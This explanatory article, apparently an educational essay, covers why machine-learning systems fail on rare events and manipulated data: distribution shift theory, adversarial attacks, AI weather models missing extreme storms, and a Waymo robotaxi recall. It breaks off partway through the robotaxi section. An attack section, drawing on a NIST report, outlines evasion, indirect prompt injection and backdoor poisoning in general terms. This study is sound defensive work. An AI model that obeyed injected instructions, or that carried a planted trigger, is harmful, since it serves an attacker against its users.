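# Why AI systems fail on rare events and manipulated data

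## What "out of distribution" means and why training gives no guarantee there

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a spam filter, people mark a large number of emails as spam or not spam, and a training algorithm adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its answers match those marks as closely as possible. Weather models, driverless taxis, readers of medical scans and chatbots are all built with versions of this procedure. It often works very well on inputs that resemble the examples, but it is much less dependable in situations the examples hardly covered, or when somebody has tampered with the input or the examples. Both weaknesses follow from what training optimises, and a little probability theory is enough to see how.

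### What training minimises

Write $x$ for an input (an email), $y$ for the correct answer (spam or not) and $f(x)$ for the model's answer. A loss function $L$ gives a number for how wrong an answer is; the simplest one is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that pairs $(x,y)$ turn up at random according to some probability distribution $P$. This is the training distribution, the statistical pattern of situations from which the examples come. The quantity a developer would like to make small is the expected risk:

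$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

It is the average loss over everything $P$ can produce, with each situation counting in proportion to its probability. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. The developer has only $n$ examples, so training minimises the average over those, the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), defines empirical risk and expected risk and gives the condition that connects them. If the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution that the model will meet in use, the empirical risk approaches the expected risk as the number of examples $n$ grows. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes classical learning theory as studying how large $n$ must be before minimising the empirical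 risk comes close to minimising the expected risk.

A model can memorise its training examples, so developers hold some examples back and test on those. Suppose a filter gets 5% of 10,000 held-out emails wrong. The standard error of that figure is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 10{,}000}$, about 0.22 percentage points, so the filter's true error under $P$ very probably lies between 4.5% and 5.5%. Developers can get this precise an estimate without understanding how the filter works inside. But the held-out emails came from the same distribution $P$ as the training emails, so the test measures only $R_P$. It does not measure $R_Q$, the filter's error if the emails in actual use follow some other distribution $Q$.

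Two models can agree on every input that $P$ can produce and give opposite answers on all other inputs. They would have the same expected risk under $P$, the same training loss and the same test score, and no amount of further data from $P$ would separate them. Which one a developer gets depends on the model's design and the details of the training algorithm. Those often lead to sensible answers on unfamiliar inputs, so the model won't necessarily fail there, but the developer needs something other than data from $P$ to find out.

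### The kinds of distribution shift

A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. To see what can differ, split the joint distribution into two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often each input $x$ occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right answer for $x$.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photos of dogs in front of grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog". The shift would not affect a model that had learned the true $P(y\mid x)$ everywhere, but a real model has learned it, at best, only for inputs like its training photos. It may also have relied on a shortcut, a feature such as the grass that predicts the label in the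 training data but not elsewhere.

In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. This happens to models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity. Once many households have rooftop solar panels, a hot and sunny afternoon leads to a different demand on the grid than it did before. Tamang and colleagues prefer the term semantic shift and include under it the arrival of a new category, such as a fox shown to a classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat" and so has no correct answer available.

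Label shift is easiest to see when the joint distribution is factored as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. The proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of people without flu have one. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu one month, a patient with a cough has a 30% chance of having flu. If 30% of patients have flu the next month, that chance rises to 77%. A model fitted to the first month's data would predict that coughing patients don't have flu, and it would be wrong about most of them in the second month.

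"Out of distribution" has more than one meaning. Tamang and colleagues apply it to any test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. In a narrower sense, a single input is out of distribution if the training distribution makes it very unlikely or impossible. The fox fits this narrower sense, but the coughing patient in the busy month does not, because the model's training data contained plenty of patients just like that one and only the proportions have changed. Similarly, a rare event is a situation that can occur but is nearly or wholly absent from the training data.

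### A bound on the error after a shift

When can one expect a classifier built from one distribution to work on another? The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider yes-or-no classification with a source distribution $S$, which supplied the training data, and a target distribution $T$, where the classifier will work. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target inputs that a classifier $h$ gets wrong, and let $H$ be the family of classifiers that training can choose from. Then for every $h$ in $H$:

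$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The error on new data is at most the error on old data, plus a distance between the two kinds of data, plus a quantity $\lambda$ that depends on whether any single classifier could do well on both.

Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree with each other on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The distance $d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest gap between those two fractions that any pair can produce. It therefore excludes differences between $S$ and $T$ that no classifier in $H$ can detect. A developer can estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs because it does not depend on the correct answers. A practical approximation is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does this, the further apart $S$ and $T$ are.

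As for $\lambda$, take the classifier $h^*$ in $H$ with the smallest sum of source error and target error. That sum is $\lambda$.

The proof bounds the target error of $h$ by the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on target inputs. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$ higher than their disagreement rate on source inputs. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms and collecting the source and target errors of $h^*$ into $\lambda$ gives the bound.

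A version of the paper's spam filter example shows the role of $\lambda$. Suppose a filter is trained for existing users and then given to a new user who receives the same mix of mail, so the distance is zero. A fifth of the mail is newsletters, which the existing users want and the new user considers spam. They agree about everything else. Any filter must misclassify each newsletter for either the existing users or the new one, so $\lambda$ is 0.20. A filter that is perfect for the existing users has an error of 20% for the new user, which is the maximum the bound allows. No amount of the existing users' mail, labelled or not, would have revealed this problem.

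*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise states, in general terms, that estimating $\lambda$ usually takes at least some labelled data from the target, and that even a distance of zero might not be enough. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), the source classifier is not guaranteed to do well on the target if $\lambda$ is too large.

The bound also becomes uninformative when the new inputs differ too much from the old ones. If the family of classifiers is flexible enough to contain two that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one, half the distance is already 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%.

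The formula is too loose, though, to calculate a useful limit on the error rate. With finite samples, Ben-David and colleagues have to add a term for estimation error, $4\sqrt{(2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta))/m'}$, where $d$ measures how flexible the family $H$ is, $m'$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each side and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a very simple family with $d = 10$, 10,000 inputs from each side and $\delta = 0.05$, this term is about 0.57, which is too large to be a useful margin on an error rate. Large neural networks are far more flexible, which makes the term even larger for the same number of inputs. The result is still useful because it separates what a developer can check from what has to be assumed.

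Stronger assumptions allow stronger results. If $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in the source and the target, a developer can weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the target than in the source. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* reports bounds on how far a classifier trained this way can fall short of the best one for the target. Weighting is of limited help with rare events because it adds no new information. Five examples with a weight of 100 count as 500 in the average but provide only the information in five, and weighting cannot help at all if the source contains no examples of the event.

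The other remedy is labelled data from the target distribution, such as messages the new spam filter user has marked. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises a weighted sum of errors, with weight $\alpha$ on target error and $1-\alpha$ on source error. They show that this sum differs from the target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda)$, so the distance between the distributions stops mattering as $\alpha$ approaches 1. But a small target sample gives a noisy estimate of target error, so a developer with only a few marked messages may do better by keeping some weight on the old mail.

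### How an average hides a rare case

The problems with rare cases described so far occur even when the distribution $P$ is the same in use as in training.

Suppose one email in 10,000 is in a language that hardly any of the filter's users write. A training set of 50,000 emails will contain about five of them. If the filter gets every email in that language wrong, its accuracy drops by 0.01 percentage points, say from 95.00% to 94.99%. The random error in a test on 10,000 emails was about 0.22 points, which is about 20 times as large. There is also a 37% chance that the test set contains no such email. If a situation occurs in one email in a million, there is a 95% chance that it appears in none of the 50,000 training emails.

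Training optimises the same average, so improving accuracy by 0.02 points on ordinary mail counts twice as much as fixing every error on the rare language. Common loss functions penalise confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones, so the five examples may influence training somewhat more than their number suggests. A large network can fit all five exactly, but that doesn't determine how it will handle a sixth email in that language.

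The small number is also a poor guide to what happens in use. A service that filters ten million emails a day would meet the one-in-10,000 case a thousand times daily. Rare situations also add up. If 500 non-overlapping situations each have a probability of one in 10,000, together they make up 5% of all inputs. And an average weights mistakes only by how often they happen, unless $L$ accounts for how much harm they do. If one particular failure does as much damage as 10,000 ordinary ones, then losing 0.01 percentage points of accuracy to it does as much harm as making an ordinary mistake on every input.

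A developer who knows about a rare case can gather a thousand instances of it and test the system on them separately. This is good practice, but it only works for cases that somebody has thought of.

### When somebody chooses the input

A spammer who discovers the filter's weakness will write every message in the neglected language. Its probability under $P$ was one in 10,000; in this spammer's mail it is 1, and the filter's error there is 100%. The relevant quantity is no longer an average over what happens to turn up. If $A(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that an attacker could submit, it is

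$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

where the maximum inside the brackets stands for the attacker's choice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use the same contrast: accuracy is average-case performance, robustness is worst-case performance. The two can pull against each other. Systems that developers optimise for accuracy alone tend to do poorly under attack, and optimising for robustness may cost accuracy.

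Attackers can also find failures faster than random testing would. Someone who fed a filter random emails would need about 10,000 tries, on average, to hit the one-in-10,000 failure. An attacker can use each answer to choose the next input, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, without any knowledge of its internals. Real attackers often use simpler methods. In one case the report describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples for which a commercial detector of phishing pages gave uncertain results. They found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

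The NIST taxonomy groups attacks by what the attacker wants to compromise, such as a system's availability, integrity or privacy, and also by the stage at which the attack takes place. The stage determines what there is to tamper with. During training, an attacker may control part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. Once the model is in use, the attacker controls what goes into it. These are the kinds that make a system give wrong or harmful output:

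| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | The input | A wrong answer on that input |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | A document or web page that a language model reads while working for someone else | The model follows the attacker's instructions |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Worse performance across the board |
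| Targeted poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Wrong answers on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training and use | Part of the training data, and later the input | Wrong answers whenever a chosen signal, the trigger, is present |

The taxonomy also covers attacks that extract private information and attempts to bypass a developer's restrictions on misuse. Indirect prompt injection has a separate cause, which is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel. An attacker who can write the material can therefore insert instructions.

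In terms of the bound, evasion changes the target distribution. The training data was sound, but the attacker supplies inputs from a different distribution. Poisoning corrupts the source distribution. The training algorithm still works as intended, but the sample it averages over no longer comes from $P$, and a low training error now includes success on the attacker's examples. Whether anyone notices depends on how the poisoning affects average performance. Availability poisoning usually shows up in the standard performance figures, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, because it degrades performance overall. A backdoor may not show up, because a clean test set contains no triggers and the trigger therefore has probability zero in the developer's test.

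Models fail on rare events and altered inputs for the same reason. Few or no training examples pushed the model towards the right answer in these cases, and the test score could not reveal this. Backdoors are slightly worse because training pushed the model towards the attacker's answer. Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as the training data or from outside it.

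A partial fix protects less against attacks than against accidents, because accidents hit weaknesses by chance while attackers search for them. If a filter has ten separate weaknesses, each equally likely to come up by accident, repairing nine cuts accidental failures by 90%, but an attacker who needs only one will use the tenth. Developers can also try to estimate the rate of accidents from records, whereas the rate of attacks depends on what the attacker stands to gain and what the defender did last.

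*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) treats lack of reliability and lack of robustness as separate causes of failure, and a guarantee against one does not automatically cover the other. A proof of robustness against attack may rest on a threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot do, but Zhao notes that natural distribution shift need not imply any such limits. For example, a proof that no tiny change to the pixels can alter a classifier's answer is no evidence about how it will handle pictures from a new camera.

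## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their data

Weather services have long made forecasts with physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into cells and solve the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps. An AI weather model is a neural network that takes in the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six or twelve hours later, usually without solving these equations. Repeating this step gives a forecast for days ahead. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading physics-based models and now often beat them on average accuracy.

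A weather model's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it forecasts the strongest storms, because they are too rare to affect the average much. Weather is a good subject for studying rare events because researchers can remove a whole class of storms from the archive, retrain the model and see how its forecasts change.

### Training without strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an AI weather model, could learn from weaker tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) how a Category 5 storm, the strongest on the hurricane scale, develops. They measured a storm's strength by the sea-level air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa, and a lower pressure means a stronger storm.

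From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 they made five training sets:

- the full data;
- the data without any snapshot in which pressure fell below 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics, which removes roughly all storms of Category 3 and above and a quarter of the snapshots;
- a control set of the same reduced size and seasonal mix, from which they deleted snapshots at random but kept every strong storm;
- the data without such low pressures in the tropical western Pacific;
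- the data without such low pressures in the tropical North Atlantic.

The researchers trained five networks on each set, 25 in total, starting each network from different random values. They tested the networks on Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, of which there were 20. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm, each from a slightly different estimate of the initial weather, so the five networks trained on a set produced 5,100 forecasts when tested on all 20 storms.

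Hurricane Lee in 2023 was a typical case. Its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. The networks trained with strong storms forecast this rise about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts went below 970 hPa, the approximate threshold for Category 5 in ERA5. The networks trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, and their forecast pressures stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Emergency planners using these networks would have received a forecast of a moderate Category 3 hurricane, with no sign that it was wrong.

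The same happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day, but the intensification they forecast slowed dramatically as the real pressure approached 988 hPa. When a forecast began with the storm already below 988 hPa, they predicted it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. The control networks did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller training set cannot be the cause of these failures.

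The networks trained without strong storms predicted global weather, storm paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms about as well as the others did, so a developer who looked only at the standard scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The networks' training data did include pressures below 988 hPa, because Sun and colleagues had left in winter storms from outside the tropics, which often reach them. But those storms did not help. A winter storm draws its energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while a tropical cyclone runs on the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. The winds around a given low pressure therefore differ between the two. The training data lacked the combination of such low pressure with the other conditions that accompany it in a tropical storm, and checking each variable separately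 would not have revealed this gap.

The networks that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin did much better. They forecast intensification for every storm tested in that basin, with pressure falling well below 970 hPa for many of them. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms performed about as well as those trained on the full data on 3 of 13 storms in that basin. They performed worse overall, perhaps because they had fewer intense storms to learn from. Sun and colleagues call this transfer between basins surprising because a network could infer a storm's region from its inputs, and so could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

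Transfer means handling an event that is new in one place because similar events occurred elsewhere in the training data. Extrapolation means handling an event stronger than any similar one in the data. FourCastNet showed some transfer but failed at extrapolation. Because of the cost of training, the experiment covered only this model and only cyclones. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to behave the same way because they learn similarly, but this is a conjecture.

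### Why squared error makes forecasts too mild

Even the networks trained on the full data made the strongest storms somewhat too weak. One possible reason has nothing to do with missing examples. Many AI weather models give a single forecast, and training minimises the square of its error. Suppose that the archive contains ten situations which look the same to the model. Nine of them lead to a storm of 990 hPa and one leads to a storm of 950. If the model forecasts $c$, its average squared error is

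$$0.9\,(c-990)^2 + 0.1\,(c-950)^2$$

This is smallest at the mean, $c = 986$, where it equals 144. A forecast of 990 scores 160 and a forecast of 950 scores 1,440. Training therefore pushes the model towards forecasting 986, a pressure that occurred in none of the ten cases and is far too mild for the strong storm.

More data of the same kind would not change the best single forecast, which would still be 986 with 10,000 such situations in the same proportions. It would change only if the model received information that distinguished the tenth situation from the other nine.

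Missing examples are a separate problem from averaging. If someone deletes the 950 hPa storm from the archive, the best single forecast becomes 990 hPa. A model that gave probabilities would also go wrong, because every remaining example would be 990. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the networks with and without strong storms in their data used the same training procedure, so averaging cannot explain the gap between them. In most other studies, the two problems occur together and are hard to separate.

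### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested finished models on real record-breaking weather. For every cell of a global grid and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017. Anything beyond those values in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. These records are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

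Researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), mainly by root mean square error over land. On all the data for 2020, the AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and Fuxi beat it on temperature at most lead times. On record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat every AI model at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

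The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on what the models can predict at each location. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records regardless of the margin, and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

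*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study from the energy trader RWE and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, claims to prove that all data-driven models underestimate record-breaking events by an amount that grows linearly with the margin by which the record is broken. But linear growth alone is weak evidence of a failure to extrapolate. If a forecaster always predicts 986 hPa, the error grows by one hectopascal for every hectopascal that a storm deepens, even if the archive contains many strong storms. The comparison with HRES is more informative, because its errors grew much less on the same events.

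Testing forecasts only on days when something extreme happened can also mislead, because a model that predicted a record every day would look excellent. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on events where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the old record, and HRES again performed best.

These models can predict some unprecedented events. GraphCast predicted the 2024 rainfall in Dubai well, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a sign that transfer may be possible when a new event resembles past extremes in other regions.

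### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in October 2026 with *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, arguing that the comparison with HRES was unfair. A model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome, which can be more extreme than the average. They instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 15 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast chance of a record is 30%.

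| | Zhang and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, one forecast each | GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with 56 and 64 forecasts |
| Physics-based model | HRES, one forecast | ECMWF ensemble of 50 forecasts, raw and statistically corrected |
| Events | Heat, cold and wind records in 2018 and 2020 | Heat records in 2022 |
| Old records taken from | ERA5, 1979–2017 | ERA5, 1979–2017 |
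| Forecasts checked against | Mainly ERA5 for the AI models and ECMWF's own analysis for HRES | Mainly ECMWF's own analysis, also ERA5 and weather stations |
| Main scores | Root mean square error, number of records predicted | Scores for probabilities, share of records missed |
| Better on records | Physics-based | AI |

One of the scores was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the raw ECMWF ensemble, and GenCast scored 21% better. Statistically correcting the ensemble for its errors in earlier years improved its score by 14%.

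The ensembles differed even more in the share of records that were hotter than all their forecasts. This share was 39–45% for the raw ECMWF ensemble, depending on the lead time, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The corrected physics-based ensemble did as well as the AI models, at 9–16%, so many of the raw ensemble's misses came from errors that a simple adjustment could fix. In London on 19 July 2022, every forecast in the raw ensemble was too cool even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models still gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

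The argument about averages explains part of what Zhang and colleagues found. A forecaster who always says 986 hPa never predicts a storm of 950, so averaging would lead to too few predicted records. The argument is weaker at explaining why HRES had smaller errors. Suppose another forecaster picks one of the ten outcomes at random. On days when the 950 hPa storm arrives, this forecaster says 990 nine times out of ten, and the root mean square error is about 38 hPa, compared with 36 for the forecaster who always says 986. To do better than the average on extreme days, a single simulation therefore needs either real information about what is coming or a tendency to predict extremes too often.

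Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was above the ECMWF ensemble's average in more than 80% of the record cases. A forecast picked at random from the ensemble would be above the average only about half the time, so something other than chance favoured HRES. The comparison does not identify what it was.

The result also depends on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Measured against the same earlier records, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022 and ECMWF's own analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the AI models lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Weather stations offered a partly independent check, since neither AI model had trained on them directly. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier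 score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. That makes the result for heat fairly convincing, but it covers only one year and one variable, and doesn't show how such models do on record cold and wind.

It is also unclear how new these records were to the models. A temperature that breaks London's July record may be common in southern Spain, so a model could have learned about such heat elsewhere. Developers had also fine-tuned both AI models on ECMWF's operational analyses, which may include hot spells from after 2017. Wessel and colleagues claim only that any limits on extrapolation did not make these forecasts worse than the physics-based ones. It is equally unclear how new Zhang and colleagues' records were, since they are also local. Unlike Sun and colleagues, neither group removed similar events from the training data, so neither can separate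 transfer between regions from extrapolation.

### The 2025 hurricane season

The US National Hurricane Center used AI models in its live operations for the first time in 2025. The season produced only 13 tropical storms in the Atlantic, but three of them became Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the Center's official forecasts with the models that were available to forecasters in time. These are average errors for the Atlantic, with position in nautical miles and maximum wind in knots:

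| Forecast | Position, 48 hours | Position, 120 hours | Wind, 48 hours | Wind, 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 49.2 | 168.5 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind ensemble mean | 41.4 | 173.1 | 12.3 | 21.9 |
| US regional hurricane model (HFAI) | 71.9 | 180.2 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| US global model (GFS) | 78.9 | 362.3 | 20.2 | 32.2 |

DeepMind's model predicted storm position better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and the two were about equal on wind. This is impressive for a season with so many violent storms, and the model made its forecasts in real time rather than in a retrospective test. In the eastern North Pacific, the model's position error at 120 hours was 87.3 nautical miles, against 111.9 for the official forecast, but its wind error was larger than the official one at every lead time. At 120 hours its wind error was 16.7 knots, against 12.0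 for the regional hurricane model.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October, would be an especially interesting case. Cangialosi and colleagues report that official forecasts of Melissa's position had low errors, but they give no separate errors for DeepMind's model on that storm. The season's averages do not show how well the model forecast Melissa's strength, because they include many forecasts of ordinary storms.

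DeepMind's model may also have seen Category 5 hurricanes in training. The archive developers usually train on contains earlier ones, including those of the 2005 season, which had more of them than 2025. If the model learned from that archive, its success does not conflict with the experiment by Sun and colleagues, whose networks also forecast Category 5 storms fairly well when the training data contained strong storms.

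Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength, assessing position and strength separately. They could compare positions for 41 storms from 2025. WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than the ECMWF ensemble did for about 90% of these storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. But both models forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference. The paper also cites another benchmark, TCBench, in which a US physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on storm tracks.

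ERA5 itself may also contribute to these weak winds, along with averaging and missing examples, because it understates the peak winds of tropical cyclones. Even a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would make them too weak. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast were fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses, in which peak winds are stronger, but the intensities in their forecasts remained close to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training data still influences the models, though they did not test this with an experiment.

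A storm's path is easier to learn than its peak wind, because large-scale winds steer the storm and those winds are not rare. This may be why models often predict a storm's track well but its intensity poorly. According to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, a study of roughly 200 storms from 2020–2025 found that two AI models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, predicted tracks very well. Pangu-Weather had large errors for the most intense storms. Aurora matched the intensities in ERA5 more closely, but both models tended to make storms' inner cores too large.

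### Possible remedies

Training a model to produce probabilities deals directly with the averaging problem. WeatherNext 2 learns by minimising the continuous ranked probability score, which for a forecast distribution $F$ and an observed value $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. The first term penalises distance from the observation, and the second gives credit for spread. In the example with ten situations, a model that always says 986 hPa has an average score of 7.2, where lower is better. Always saying 990 scores 4.0. Giving 990 a probability of 90% and 950 a probability of 10% scores 3.6, so training now favours a forecast that includes the strong storm. But if the archive lacks the 950 hPa storm, a forecast of 990 with certainty gets a perfect score of zero, and training pushes the probability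 of the strong storm towards nothing. Probabilistic training cannot replace missing examples.

A different loss function can also sharpen a single forecast without adding any storms to the data. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed only GraphCast's loss function, and the size of the smallest features it represented well fell from 1,250 km to 160 km.

One way to supply the missing examples is to generate them. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of a rainstorm and generates many possible continuations. They used ten years of rainfall data from southeast Texas. To test whether the model could go beyond its data, they withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane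 Harvey in 2017, and generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak, and this share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

This looks like extrapolation, but on an easier task than the one FourCastNet failed. Tsao and colleagues instructed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict one. They also withheld only combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data could still contain storms as long as the withheld ones or as intense, but not both. StormGen's output was also too wet. For Harvey, the median continuation put 268 mm of rain on two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues recommend the generated storms for stress-testing flood defences and warn against estimating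 storm frequencies from them without calibration. They did not train a forecasting model on the generated storms, and the forecasts of any model trained on them would inherit their errors.

Another idea is to change the random noise from which generative models such as GenCast produce a forecast. The noise usually follows a normal distribution, in which a value at least six standard deviations from the mean occurs about twice in a billion draws. In a heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, it occurs about once in 500. A network can reach extreme values more easily from heavier-tailed noise. But the noise carries no information about which conditions lead to an extreme storm, or how wind and pressure should fit together in one, so the network still has to learn this from examples.

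Physics could supply some of this knowledge. One option is to make a network's forecasts obey a known law. In a mature tropical cyclone, above the layer of air that rubs against the surface, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a factor for the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, and the Rice researchers found the same kind of error in Pangu-Weather and Aurora. But the FourCastNet networks trained on the full data also made this error, and they still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. The missing balance therefore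 does not explain why the networks trained without strong storms failed. Enforcing the balance might give a storm a realistic structure and still leave it far too weak, because a weak storm can satisfy the equation as well as a strong one can.

A fuller hybrid keeps the equations of motion in the forecast and uses a neural network only for processes too small or too complicated to simulate directly, such as cloud formation. The equations hold at both 990 and 950 hPa, which gives this design a better basis for extrapolating to stronger storms. But the network still depends on past examples, and in a tropical cyclone the processes it handles may include the one that drives the storm, the release of heat as water condenses.

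## Robotaxis on flooded roads and beside stopped school buses

Unlike a weather model, which only issues a forecast, a driverless taxi must act on its own reading of a scene within seconds. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Robotaxi software uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to identify the objects around the car, then predicts how they will move and chooses a path. Learned models usually handle much of this process, and engineers can add hand-written rules at any stage. When a robotaxi behaves dangerously in an unusual situation, the software may have failed to recognise the situation, or it may have recognised it and responded badly. Extra training examples may fix a recognition failure but not a badly written rule.

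Official records document three Waymo failures well. Companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and California's utilities commission can demand answers about robotaxi services. A robotaxi recall is normally a software update or a new operating limit, with no visit to a garage. The recall reports are Waymo's own account of what went wrong.

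### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio and mentions no injuries. Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 3,791 cars, saying that on faster roads they may slow down for such water but not stop.

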